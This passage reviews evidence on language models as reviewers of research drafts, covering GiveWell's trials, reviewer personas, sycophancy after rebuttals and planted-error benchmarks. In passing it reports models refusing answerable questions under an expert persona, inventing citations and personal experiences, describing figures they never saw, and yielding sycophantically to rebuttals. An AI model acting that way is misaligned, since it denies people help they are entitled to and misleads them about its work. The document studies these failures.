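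Assuming a 40-hour week, the core team alone spent about 400 hours per charity, or 320 times the 75 minutes in the model trial. The exercise revealed four mistakes and ten other issues that GiveWell had neglected. The most consequential mistake was relying on a single source for the number of deaths from disease. A United Nations estimate of malaria deaths among young children in Chad was about 2.5 times the one GiveWell had used. After looking into the discrepancy, GiveWell directed more than $29 million in new funding to malaria programmes there.

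GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that addressing the issues led to about $37 million in 2024 grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million that it would have made, out of a total of roughly $340 million. These figures are rough and reflect the follow-up research as well as the original exercise.

GiveWell has no similar estimate for the model's criticisms, so the two methods can't be compared by money moved per hour. It did not expect those criticisms to cause major changes to its grants. The human exercise clearly had more effect, but it also took far more work and covered the charities that receive the most money. The human team did not raise every possible problem either. Someone later argued, for example, that a review GiveWell used for its vitamin A research showed signs of *publication bias*,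 which arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published.

Other problems are found only when someone collects new data. GiveWell commissioned an independent survey of chlorine dispensers in Uganda and Malawi after early evidence from Kenya suggested that fewer people were using them than routine monitoring indicated. The survey led to an estimate of roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million. A model that reads the programme's documents can question the monitoring method, but it cannot visit households to test their water.

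The reviewing model can suggest a test for someone else to do. In the trial, it recommended checking blood samples to see whether children had taken the second and third doses of their malaria drugs, which caregivers give at home. By August 2026, GiveWell was funding such tests in Burkina Faso. But staff had identified this concern before the trial, so the model may not have influenced the decision.

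### A six-stage alternative

Tsondo, a self-described AI architect from outside GiveWell, argued that the poor results came from the way GiveWell had organised the task. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026), Tsondo proposed dividing the work among several *agents*, each a model with its own instructions and material:

1. A decomposer divides the research into separate questions.
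2. Investigators each take one question and propose criticisms without citing evidence. Each has a short brief on the data GiveWell uses and the adjustments it has already made.
3. A verifier checks the factual claims and looks for real sources.
4. A quantifier runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how the result changes when a relevant figure does.
5. A pair of agents tests the remaining criticisms by arguing over them.
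6. A synthesizer writes the final report.

The design addresses the main faults that GiveWell reported. The short briefs should prevent criticisms of methods that GiveWell doesn't use, and the separate verifier should catch invented sources. The quantifier replaces a guess about the size of an effect with a calculation, although the result still depends on how far someone thinks the figure should move.

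The first run, on water chlorination, cost around $30. The investigators produced 31 criticisms, of which the verifier passed 30 and 28 survived the adversarial stage, a success rate of about 90%. Tsondo later reported rates of 84% for water, 100% for bed nets and 82% for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, with no invented citations. He compared these rates with GiveWell's 15–30%.

GiveWell's figures reflect whether its researchers thought a criticism was worth their time, whereas Tsondo's show how many criticisms passed the system's own checks. A criticism can be correct and affect a number in the spreadsheet but still be familiar to GiveWell or too small to matter. Tsondo acknowledged that the high pass rate in the first run might mean the filters were too permissive.

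Judging some of the findings requires knowledge that only GiveWell's staff have. For example, one of the system's criticisms was that all three cost-effectiveness models treat changing quantities, such as how consistently people keep using a programme, as constant. This could be an important oversight or a deliberate simplification, so Tsondo asked GiveWell which it was.

Readers of the post raised two further objections. One asked whether the improvement came from the model, since Tsondo used Claude and GiveWell's baseline came from ChatGPT. Tsondo replied that any decent model would have given the same result, but offered no test that changed only the model or only the design. Another reader suspected that GiveWell's write-up had influenced the system's answers. Tsondo said the verifier had not consulted GiveWell and the system had found problems that GiveWell's trial missed. However, the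 output of GiveWell's model already included one of the system's four most serious findings on water, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine, though without a verified source.

In GiveWell's response, Phillips thanked Tsondo and said that GiveWell had since built its own system of several agents, which performed better than the method in the original trial. Most of the agents play different red-team personas, and others check quality. Staff had previously suspected that such complexity would bring only marginal gains, so their experience gives Tsondo's argument some support. But Phillips gave no figures for the new system and did not say how many of Tsondo's criticisms were useful, so GiveWell's staff, who are best placed to judge the 82–100% figures, have not confirmed them.

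Phillips had also predicted that a first review by a model would be worthwhile for almost every programme by the end of 2026. GiveWell was more cautious in *Pressure-Testing Our Research as GiveWell Grows*, a podcast episode recorded on 21 August 2026. It had developed a model that, with human oversight, could catch errors in cost-effectiveness spreadsheets that staff previously had to find by tedious checking. GiveWell reported "more limited success" in using AI to find weaknesses in the research itself. An error in a spreadsheet is usually easier to confirm than a claim that better housing explains part of a fall in malaria.

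## Reviewer personas and what they change

A persona prompt, like those in GiveWell's newer system, gives a model a few sentences of instructions without retraining it. It can change which topics the model raises, how it words its criticisms and how harsh its verdict is, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

Writers mainly use two kinds of reviewer persona. An *expert persona*, such as a statistician, is meant to find technical flaws. A *stakeholder persona*, such as a local official, is meant to predict how people affected by a plan would respond to it, which requires knowing what those people think.

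### One model as 13 reviewers

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested personas on papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Its dataset, ICLR-2k, contains 1,963 of the 11,672 submissions, of which 893 were accepted and 1,070 were rejected or withdrawn.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b played all 13 reviewers. Each persona received the paper's text, ICLR's reviewer guidelines and a summary of related research. It then listed strengths and weaknesses, supported each judgement with a passage from the paper or the summary, and recommended acceptance or rejection.

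Three of the personas differed in their attitude to the paper. The *critical* persona looked for flaws, the *permissive* one assumed good faith and stressed strengths, and the *default* one followed the guidelines without leaning either way. Most of the others focused on one aspect of the paper. For example, the *empiricist* examined data, comparisons and statistics, the *theorist* examined the logic of the ideas, and the *pedagogical* reviewer examined how clearly the paper explained them.

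The table shows how often a reviewer's verdict matched the conference's decision.

| Reviewer | Verdicts matching ICLR's decision |
|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9% |
| Default | 70.6% |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% |
| Critical | 53.6% |
| Permissive | 46.8% |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% |
| Metareviewer reading all personas | 81.8% |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9% |

Rejecting every paper without reading it would score 54.5%, and accepting every paper would score 45.5%. The critical and permissive personas scored close to these baselines, so their verdicts carried almost no information about the paper. The personas with a particular interest did much better, but only about as well as the default reviewer. The theorist scored 1.3 points higher than the default, and the empiricist scored three points lower.

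The personas' interests did affect how harsh they were. The theorist accepted 76.0% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and rejected 68.4% of the others. The empiricist accepted only 45.4% of the first group and rejected 87.1% of the second. (Sahu and colleagues label these figures as error rates, but they fit the accuracies in the table only if they are shares of correct verdicts.) A writer who chooses an empiricist for its interest in data may therefore also get a harsher reviewer.

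The rest of the prompt mattered at least as much as the persona. When given only the paper, the empiricist accepted 84.0% of the accepted papers. Adding ICLR's guidelines reduced this to 43.8%, a larger change than switching from the theorist to the empiricist.

Sahu and colleagues print three personas' reviews of a rejected paper about using a very small model to hide watermarks in images. The empiricist complained that every result came from a single run, the theorist said the main formula merely rearranged a familiar one, and the pedagogical reviewer said the central ideas needed diagrams. The empiricist recommended acceptance and the other two recommended rejection. All three asked how much extra memory and time the training method needed, so only some of the criticisms varied with the persona.

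The pedagogical reviewer also objected to missing figures and to line numbers in the middle of the text. Both problems probably arose when the researchers converted the PDF to text, which would have dropped the figures and mixed the line numbers from the margin of ICLR's submission format into the body. A persona that focuses on figures can't assess them if it receives only the text.

Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If each of two reviewers accepts half the papers, they will agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 75%. The default persona reached about 0.5. The critical and permissive personas scored near or below zero with the other reviewers, and kappa between human reviewers and the models was only 0.1 to 0.2.

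### Combining the personas

The most accurate verdicts came from using the same model as a *metareviewer*, which read all the reviews and a reply to them. It checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and the literature summary, discarded the unsupported ones and weighed the rest. It was 81.8% accurate, about 11 percentage points above the default persona and almost seven above a majority vote.

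Larger panels were not always better. A metareview combining the reviews from the theorist, empiricist and pedagogical personas was 74.8% accurate, but adding Sahu and colleagues' "base" reviewers cut accuracy to 61.2%.

It is also unclear how much of the metareviewer's success came from the different personas. Harsh and lenient reviewers may have cancelled each other out, but the fact-checking could have helped just as much. The experiment had no panel of 13 default reviewers, which would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of reading the paper 13 times.

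The comparison with human reviewers is not entirely fair to the model. Yixing Jiang and Andrew Ng, who built a free reviewing tool, found that one human's score predicted ICLR's decisions better than their tool's score did. But the human score had helped determine those decisions, as they point out in *Tech Overview*. The same applies to the 83.9% in the table. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that ICLR's decisions are also an imperfect standard.

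A reviewer can reach the correct verdict but give bad criticisms. To assess the reviews themselves, Sahu and colleagues had a judge model compare their text in pairs for depth, balance, clarity and usefulness. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The empiricist scored 1558, the default reviewer 1136 and the critical reviewer 423. At those ratings, the empiricist's review would beat the default one about 92% of the time.

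Giving a reviewer a specific interest may therefore improve its criticisms even when it does not improve its verdict. But the judge rated the average human review at only 540 and may have favoured longer reviews, as people did in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment. No expert checked whether the empiricist's criticisms were correct.

### Verdicts after a rebuttal

At many conferences, authors can answer their reviewers before the final decision. In ReviewerToo, the same model wrote this *rebuttal* on the authors' behalf. It answered the most severe criticisms and could offer changes, such as releasing code or running another experiment. The personas then reconsidered their verdicts.

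| Persona | Accepted papers it accepted: before → after | Rejected papers it rejected: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 76.0% → 88.0% | 68.4% → 44.5% |
| Pedagogical | 48.7% → 76.3% | 88.8% → 49.8% |
| Empiricist | 45.4% → 73.5% | 87.1% → 48.5% |

All three personas became more lenient towards both good and bad papers. Some of this was an improvement, because the empiricist had been too harsh on accepted papers. But the verdicts became less accurate overall, and F1 scores fell by between 5 and 10 points.

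Sahu and colleagues suspect that the reviewer was sycophantic and gave way because it treated the rebuttal as coming from a human author. It may also have treated a promised experiment as a completed one. An objection may still be right even if a reviewer model withdraws it after the writer argues, so the writer still has to check it against the draft.

### Did an expert prompt make criticism more human?

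Yang and colleagues compared human reviews of 600 ICLR papers with two sets of reviews by Google's Gemma 3 model. One set came from a standard prompt based on ICLR's instructions, and the other from an expert prompt that emphasised what experienced reviewers tend to care about, such as the importance of the problem, alternative explanations and whether the evidence supports the claims.

| Measure | Human reviewers | Standard prompt | Expert prompt |
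|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses concerning ideas, contribution or significance | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Depth of argument, from 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses that are both of this kind and well argued | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Questions that guide a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt mostly exaggerated the model's tendencies. It closed about 40% of the gap between the model's reviews and people's in how often they raised larger scientific issues. But the model's arguments were already more formal than people's, and the prompt made that difference more than seven times as large. It also made the model's questions less useful for revising a paper.

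On the depth score, a bare claim gets 1, a claim with evidence gets 2, and a claim that also explains why the evidence matters gets 3. In the bus memo, "the budget leaves out chargers" would get 1. A reviewer could raise the score to 3 by quoting the budget and explaining that buses can't run without chargers, so the true cost must be higher. This would make the criticism easier to check without adding a new one.

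Gemma also classified the criticisms, which makes the depth figures less certain. People who checked a sample agreed with Gemma only 65% of the time on whether a criticism was reasoned, compared with 89% for another model, Qwen 3. The study did not measure whether the criticisms were correct, so a better-argued list may contain just as many false positives.

### Expert personas do not add expertise

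Controlled tests of expert personas mostly use questions with known answers. In *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report from the Wharton business school, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues gave six models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt. Some prompts described the model as a world-class expert in a particular subject, others as a layperson or a small child, and one had no persona.

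On the science questions, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On the other set, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8.9 points as an engineering expert, but the other five models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The layperson and child personas often reduced accuracy.

A mismatched expert persona could be worse than none. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer questions outside its assigned field, it refused in about 42% of trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The persona stopped the model from using knowledge it still had. Similarly, a writer who asks a model to review a draft as a sceptical economist may get less help with the statistics.

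*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually either helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the persona reduced accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in some cases. The researchers' remedies worked only for the largest models. University of Southern California researchers found in 2026 that personas improved tone and formatting but reduced factual accuracy, according to Search Engine Journal. The models best at following instructions gained the most in tone and lost the most in accuracy.

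These tests measure whether a model can recall or work out an answer, whereas a reviewer must also decide what to look for. A model may know that comparing new buses with old ones is unfair but never check the memo for such a comparison. Telling it to examine every comparison could prompt that check without mentioning an expert. Basil and colleagues recommend such task-specific instructions over personas. Zubeldia and colleagues use a 978-line prompt to test how far a long checklist helps a model find errors.

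### Simulated stakeholders and real ones

A stakeholder persona is harder to test because researchers need real people's objections to the same document. US federal agencies collect such objections when they publish draft regulations and invite comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used these comments to test five models on 558 sets of draft regulations. The newest model was GPT-5.

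The researchers first asked each model what comments the public was likely to submit. They then asked it to comment as each of seven personas: a company or trade association, a labour union, an advocacy group, an expert organisation, a state or local government agency, a law firm and an ordinary citizen. They told the union persona, for example, to focus on safety, jobs and fair labour standards, and to cite experience at work. A judge model compared the resulting points with 43,371 points from real comments. In a blind check of 52 comparisons, a person agreed with the judge on 87%.

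Without a persona, 18.1% of GPT-5's points matched something a real commenter had said. With the seven personas, 20.3% did. The share of the commenters' points that GPT-5 covered rose more, from 37.8% to 60.4%, mostly because it wrote about three times as many points.

The personas also represented their own groups poorly. Across the models, a persona's points matched those of its own group 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and those of other groups 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. So a simulated union predicted what real unions would say only slightly better than a simulated company did.

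The personas did change which side the model took. When GPT-5 and a real union addressed the same point, GPT-5 agreed with the union 76% of the time when given the persona of a government agency, but 51% of the time when given that of an ordinary citizen.

The models also had a typical way of objecting, and Spangher and colleagues found that personas largely didn't change it. The table compares GPT-5 mini, without a persona, with real commenters.

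| Share of points that | GPT-5 mini | Real commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a change to the regulation | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Appeal to values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Draw on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A simulated opponent is therefore likely to suggest an amendment where a real one would reject the plan. If the town official asked a model to respond to the memo as a bus driver, the model might generate a request for a clearer training schedule, while actual drivers might object that the new buses will put mechanics out of work.

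Prompts can add the appearance of experience or evidence. Asked to comment on a fuel regulation as an ordinary citizen, GPT-5 mini made up a family farm and a local fuel plant that had cut its shifts, and wrote, "I saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town." A prompt that asked for legal arguments raised the share of points citing a statute from 1.0% to 85.8%, compared with 15.9% in real comments. Spangher and colleagues think many of the citations were probably invented.

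When GPT-5 received facts from comments on other regulations, the share of its points that matched a real comment rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, about three times the gain from personas. A writer who wants a model to respond as a group of patients would could likewise give it interviews with those patients or complaints they have made.

Like other measures of overlap, these figures don't measure how good a model's criticisms are. Spangher and colleagues used only one short prompt for each persona, and a more detailed prompt might do better. The personas did not include patients or customers, although some citizens who commented may have been both.

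*DOCKET* doesn't directly measure stereotyping, and the nearest evidence comes from opinion surveys. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) compares the gaps that models predicted between men's and women's opinions with what people familiar with the topic expected. These people expected a significant gap on abortion. Three versions of GPT-3.5 predicted gaps of 1.09 to 2.09 points, while GPT-4 predicted a gap of only 0.07, which was not significant. They expected no significant gap on gold, but all three versions of GPT-3.5 predicted one.

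A model can exaggerate the differences between groups or erase them, and a newer model may make the opposite mistake. The models tested are old, and answering a survey is easier than criticising a document, but both errors would matter in a review. An exaggerated persona might give every official the same worry about budgets. If the model erased the differences, officials, patients and opponents would all sound like the model itself.

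A more modest use is to ask the model who is missing. *The Empty Chair* (2025) prompts GPT-4o to read a transcript of students discussing their university's sustainability policies and describe three stakeholders absent from the conversation. Listing those people takes less knowledge than speaking for them, and the writer can then contact some of them, as GiveWell planned to do with local officials.

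### Sycophancy and fault-finding on demand

A sycophantic reviewer praises a weak draft because the writer seems to want praise. A reviewer that finds faults on demand objects even to a sound draft. Both respond more to the request than to the draft. ReviewerToo has extreme examples of each, a permissive persona that accepted almost everything and a critical persona that rejected almost everything.

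The number of criticisms is therefore poor evidence of a draft's quality. When Spangher and colleagues did not tell GPT-5 mini how many points to make, it made a median of 46 for each set of regulations. Real commenters made from 3 to 12,857, and the two numbers were only weakly related. A model told to find 15 flaws is even less likely to stop at three. It may add trivial points or make small problems sound serious, which scientists also noticed in Kim and colleagues' study.

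A model can also adjust its evidence to fit an expected verdict. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) examined how scoring guidance changed models' reports on 98 pieces of British health research that specialists had already scored. When the guidance raised a score that had been too low, the report tended to emphasise strengths more and weaknesses less. When it lowered a score that had been too high, the report put less emphasis on the work's novelty. The guidance brought these scores closer to the specialists', but misleading guidance could presumably move scores further away.

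The draft's tone also affects the verdict. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that reviewer models substantially preferred papers rewritten in more confident language with the same content. The rewording often turned a rejection into an acceptance or the reverse. A writer can test for this by submitting a cautious and a confident version of the same draft in separate sessions. If the verdicts differ, they depend partly on the wording.

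The gap between ReviewerToo's default and critical personas suggests that a neutral prompt is safer for an overall verdict. A sceptical prompt may still be useful for listing possible objections, because the writer can discard the bad ones. Sahu and colleagues did not test whether their critical persona found real flaws that the default one missed.

### How severity differs between models

Models differ in severity even with the same instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference for research led by AI, where three models used the same prompt to review all 253 complete submissions and score them from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4, without seeing the models' reviews.

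| Reviewer model | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The conference adopted the NeurIPS guidelines. On the NeurIPS scale, 2 means reject and 4 means borderline accept, so the choice of model alone could turn a typical rejection into a possible acceptance. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results.

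The gap between Gemini's scores and the human scores may overstate how generous Gemini is. Humans scored only the papers that the models had rated highly on average, so the sample favoured papers that Gemini had overrated. Across all the papers, without that selection, Gemini's average score was still almost two points above GPT-5's.

The organisers had tried to prevent such differences by adjusting the prompt to maximise the correlation between the models' scores and human scores on past ICLR papers. But correlation measures whether two reviewers rank papers similarly, not whether they are equally harsh. A model that gives three papers 4, 5 and 6 correlates perfectly with a human who gives them 1, 2 and 3. At the conference, the average correlation between the models' scores was 0.48.

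A lenient model can also give a harsh review for a bad reason. According to *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an analysis of the conference's public reviews, the most generous reviewer gave one paper the lowest possible score because it cited "GPT-5-2025-08-07", a model the reviewer treated as nonexistent. The analysis counts this as a success, but that is the real name of a version of GPT-5, which was also reviewing for the conference. The reviewer lacked a recent fact, as Song's outside reviewers sometimes did, and a web search might have supplied it, but no persona could have.

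In the same analysis, every model review had a self-rated confidence of 5 out of 5, even though the highest and lowest scores differed by at least three points on 49% of papers. These figures need some caution because AI tools collected and analysed the data, as the author explains in a blog post of the same title.

Jiang and Ng calibrated their tool's severity against human scores instead of giving it a persona. The model scores a paper on seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of its experiments. A formula fitted to the human scores of 150 ICLR papers then combines the seven scores into one. On 147 other papers, the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer's, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

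Few writers have 150 scored drafts, but they can test a model on a few old drafts whose outcomes they know. The town official, for example, could also submit an old memo that the council approved and one that it sent back. If the model gives all three memos 4 out of 6, its score for the new one means little, though some of its criticisms may still be worth reading.

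## Planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers

A persona can't supply knowledge a model lacks, so a writer may gain more by choosing a better model, giving it a checklist or letting it run code. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how each affects the number of errors a reviewer finds. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and tested twelve reviewer systems. One was their own system, Skepthical, which checks calculations by computer and downloads papers a draft cites.

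### The errors

The astrophysics preprints all appeared on one day in April 2026 and the machine-learning ones on one day in July. Every model in the study has training data that ends before both dates, so the models could not have memorised the original papers. A language model planted the errors, and a program rejected any edit that altered a citation key or stopped the document from compiling.

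There were four types of error, each at three levels of severity. These examples come from the astrophysics papers.

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A figure quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A result from observations becomes a prediction from simulations | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A ratio of 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract only | A 200-fold speed-up cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes instead of 4 | 40% of models are impossible and "the remaining 75%" are acceptable |
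| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | A formula adds a mass to quantities that have no units |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The paper cites "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere in it | The abstract says a method's cost grows steeply, but the body says it grows mildly |

The labels describe how conspicuous an error should be, not how much it matters to the paper's conclusions. They were also imperfect guides to difficulty. Among the systems that found more than a handful of errors, average detection of citation errors in the machine-learning papers rose from 22% for subtle ones to 31% for clear ones and 52% for blatant ones. For general errors, detection was highest for blatant ones (81%) but higher for subtle ones (71%) than for clear ones (45%), because a typo is easier to spot than a reference to checks that nobody reported.

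### Scoring the reviews

Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared every review with the list of planted errors and voted on which errors the review had identified. When the panel's verdict was uncertain, the Anthropic judge decided again with access to the whole paper. All three judges agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 first-round verdicts.

One of the researchers repeated 132 of these decisions for a single paper, without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written each review. The researcher agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

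The judges did not favour reviews by models from their own developer. This differs from the self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues found, perhaps because checking a review against a list depends less on taste than choosing the better of two summaries.

### Choosing the model

Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. In the machine-learning papers, they found 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%, respectively. A writer who tried only Gemini with this prompt might have concluded that language models can't check papers.

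The table shows the astrophysics results by type of error. The long prompt is the 978-line set of instructions, and Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.7.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude, one sentence | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini, one sentence | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
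| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude, long prompt | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini, long prompt | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

There were only about 45 errors of each type, so the figures for a single type are often uncertain by 10 to 15 points in either direction. The models differ by much more than that with the one-sentence prompt, especially in mathematics.

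Jiang and Ng's free reviewing tool found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, although it reads only the first 15 pages of a paper. Two small models trained for reviewing found far fewer. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.1%, and a detector from *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) found 2.3%. Both also found less than 3% of the errors in machine learning, the field they were trained on. *PaperAudit-Bench* reports competitive results for its small detectors on its own planted errors, so a good score on one set of errors may not carry over to another.

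### A checklist helps weaker models most

The long prompt combines the instructions that Skepthical gives its agents, such as instructions to compare quantities that appear in more than one section and to match every mention of a figure or table to the figure or table itself. Because the prompt is almost 6,000 words long, Zubeldia and colleagues also wrote a 471-word version that lists the four kinds of error to look for, with a short example of each.

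The table shows the share of errors found with the one-sentence prompt, the 471-word prompt and the long prompt, in that order.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 68.9% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 76.1% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 52.5% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 65.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 20.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 48.9% → 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% → 53.1% → 61.0% | 34.4% → 66.7% → 73.3% |

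The long prompt added 25 points to Gemini's score on the astrophysics papers and 17 to Claude's, but less than one to GPT-5.5's. It helped all three models on the machine-learning papers. The 471-word prompt usually produced more than half of the gain, and GPT-5.5 did better with it than with the long prompt on astrophysics. A writer can therefore get much of the benefit by naming the kinds of error to check for, without detailed instructions on how to check for them.

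Earlier studies found the same effect with weaker models. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when asked specifically for errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and tested two older models whose weights anyone can download. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, tables and figures.

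Alharbi also tested whether giving the models a paper's figures helps. With an ordinary prompt, both models found fewer errors with the figures than with the text alone. Neither reliably checked a false description against the figure, and half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received. Newer models may handle images better, but a reviewer's comment on a chart doesn't prove that it looked at the chart.

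### Getting a model to use its tools

In this study, Claude Code could read files, run Python and fetch other papers before answering. With the one-sentence prompt, it only read the paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than a single call to the same model (28.8% against 36.7% on astrophysics).

With the long prompt, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts in the astrophysics runs, where it had previously written none, and its overall detection rate rose by 32 points. Not all of the gain came from running code, because the long prompt also helped Claude without tools. With the same prompt, Claude Code's detection rate was higher than a single call's by 12 points for numerical errors and 16 points for mathematical ones. On the machine-learning papers, which had fewer equations, tools made no significant difference.

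Even with the long prompt, Claude Code used only some of its tools. It never ran the computer algebra program that the prompt recommended, and it never opened a cited paper. Skepthical requires both kinds of check. For citations, it works as follows:

1. A model picks the most important claims that rely on other papers, one for every ten thousand characters of text, up to ten.
2. Other models match each claim to an entry in the reference list, and the program downloads the cited paper.
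3. Another model reads the cited paper and decides whether it supports the claim fully, weakly or partially, contradicts it, or is about something else.
4. The first model then picks up to three more claims that look suspicious, and the system checks those too.

On astrophysics, this procedure gave Skepthical a large lead in finding citation errors, but on machine learning the lead disappeared.

| Citation errors found | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
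|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude, long prompt | 20.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini, long prompt | 11.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% |

The models did better on the machine-learning papers partly because those errors needed less research. Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude to classify the errors, and it rated 14 of the 45 as ones that someone familiar with the field could reject without opening the cited paper, for example because the text credited a well-known method to the wrong people. Only four of the astrophysics errors were of this kind. The models also seem to have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature, since they found more of the errors that did require the cited paper. The researchers estimate that the mix of errors explains about a quarter of the models' improvement between the two fields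 and that greater knowledge explains the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in machine learning, which may also have affected how hard the errors were to find. Still, the results suggest that looking up sources matters most in subjects where the reviewer's knowledge is weakest. A model reviewing the town official's memo may recall a famous study of air pollution, but it would have to open an obscure local report to check its contents.

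Skepthical still missed about half of the citation errors in both fields. In the astrophysics papers, this was mainly because it didn't select the altered claims for checking. A writer who wants a particular citation checked should therefore name it or attach the source.

Skepthical's numerical checks contributed more than its mathematical ones. Two models from different developers list numerical statements from the paper, a third reads the quoted passages without seeing their answers, and a Python program does the arithmetic only when all three agree on the number. In the astrophysics reviews, the section on numbers identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical found. The section on mathematics identified only seven of the 31 mathematical errors, and models reading the whole paper found most of the others.

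GPT-5.5's results with the 471-word prompt make it less clear that Skepthical's complexity is worthwhile. Skepthical did not find a significantly larger share of the errors, scoring 70.6% against 68.9% on astrophysics and 76.7% against 76.1% on machine learning. Each astrophysics review by Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41, while a single call with the long prompt took about two minutes and cost an average of $0.55. Skepthical also combines models from three developers, which may account for some of its success. Its clearest advantage over the short checklist was that it raised fewer false alarms.

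### False positives

To measure false positives, Zubeldia and colleagues ran every system on the unaltered papers. GPT-4.1 extracted the criticisms from each review, leaving out tentative ones, and judge models and programs identified those that were clearly false. The table shows the share of these criticisms judged false with the one-sentence, 471-word and long prompts.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
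|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% → 17.1% → 3.4% | 9.2% → 21.4% → 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% → 19.3% → 5.2% | 5.9% → 10.9% → 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% → 27.3% → 5.6% | 3.5% → 21.4% → 22.7% |
| Claude Code | 7.4% → 16.7% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 12.0% → 6.8% |

Skepthical's rates were 2.8% and 4.0%. The 471-word prompt therefore made models find more real errors but also report more errors that didn't exist, mostly in mathematics.

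Mathematical criticisms were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical criticisms of astrophysics papers and 67% of those of machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Mathematical criticisms accounted for half of all false positives. A writer who receives an objection to an equation should work through the equation again before changing it, even if the reviewer has been right about everything else.

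A prompt can produce a higher rate of false criticisms but fewer of them in total. On machine learning, GPT-5.5 made 131 definite criticisms with the one-sentence prompt, of which 12 (9.2%) were false. With the long prompt, it made 69, of which nine (13.0%) were false.

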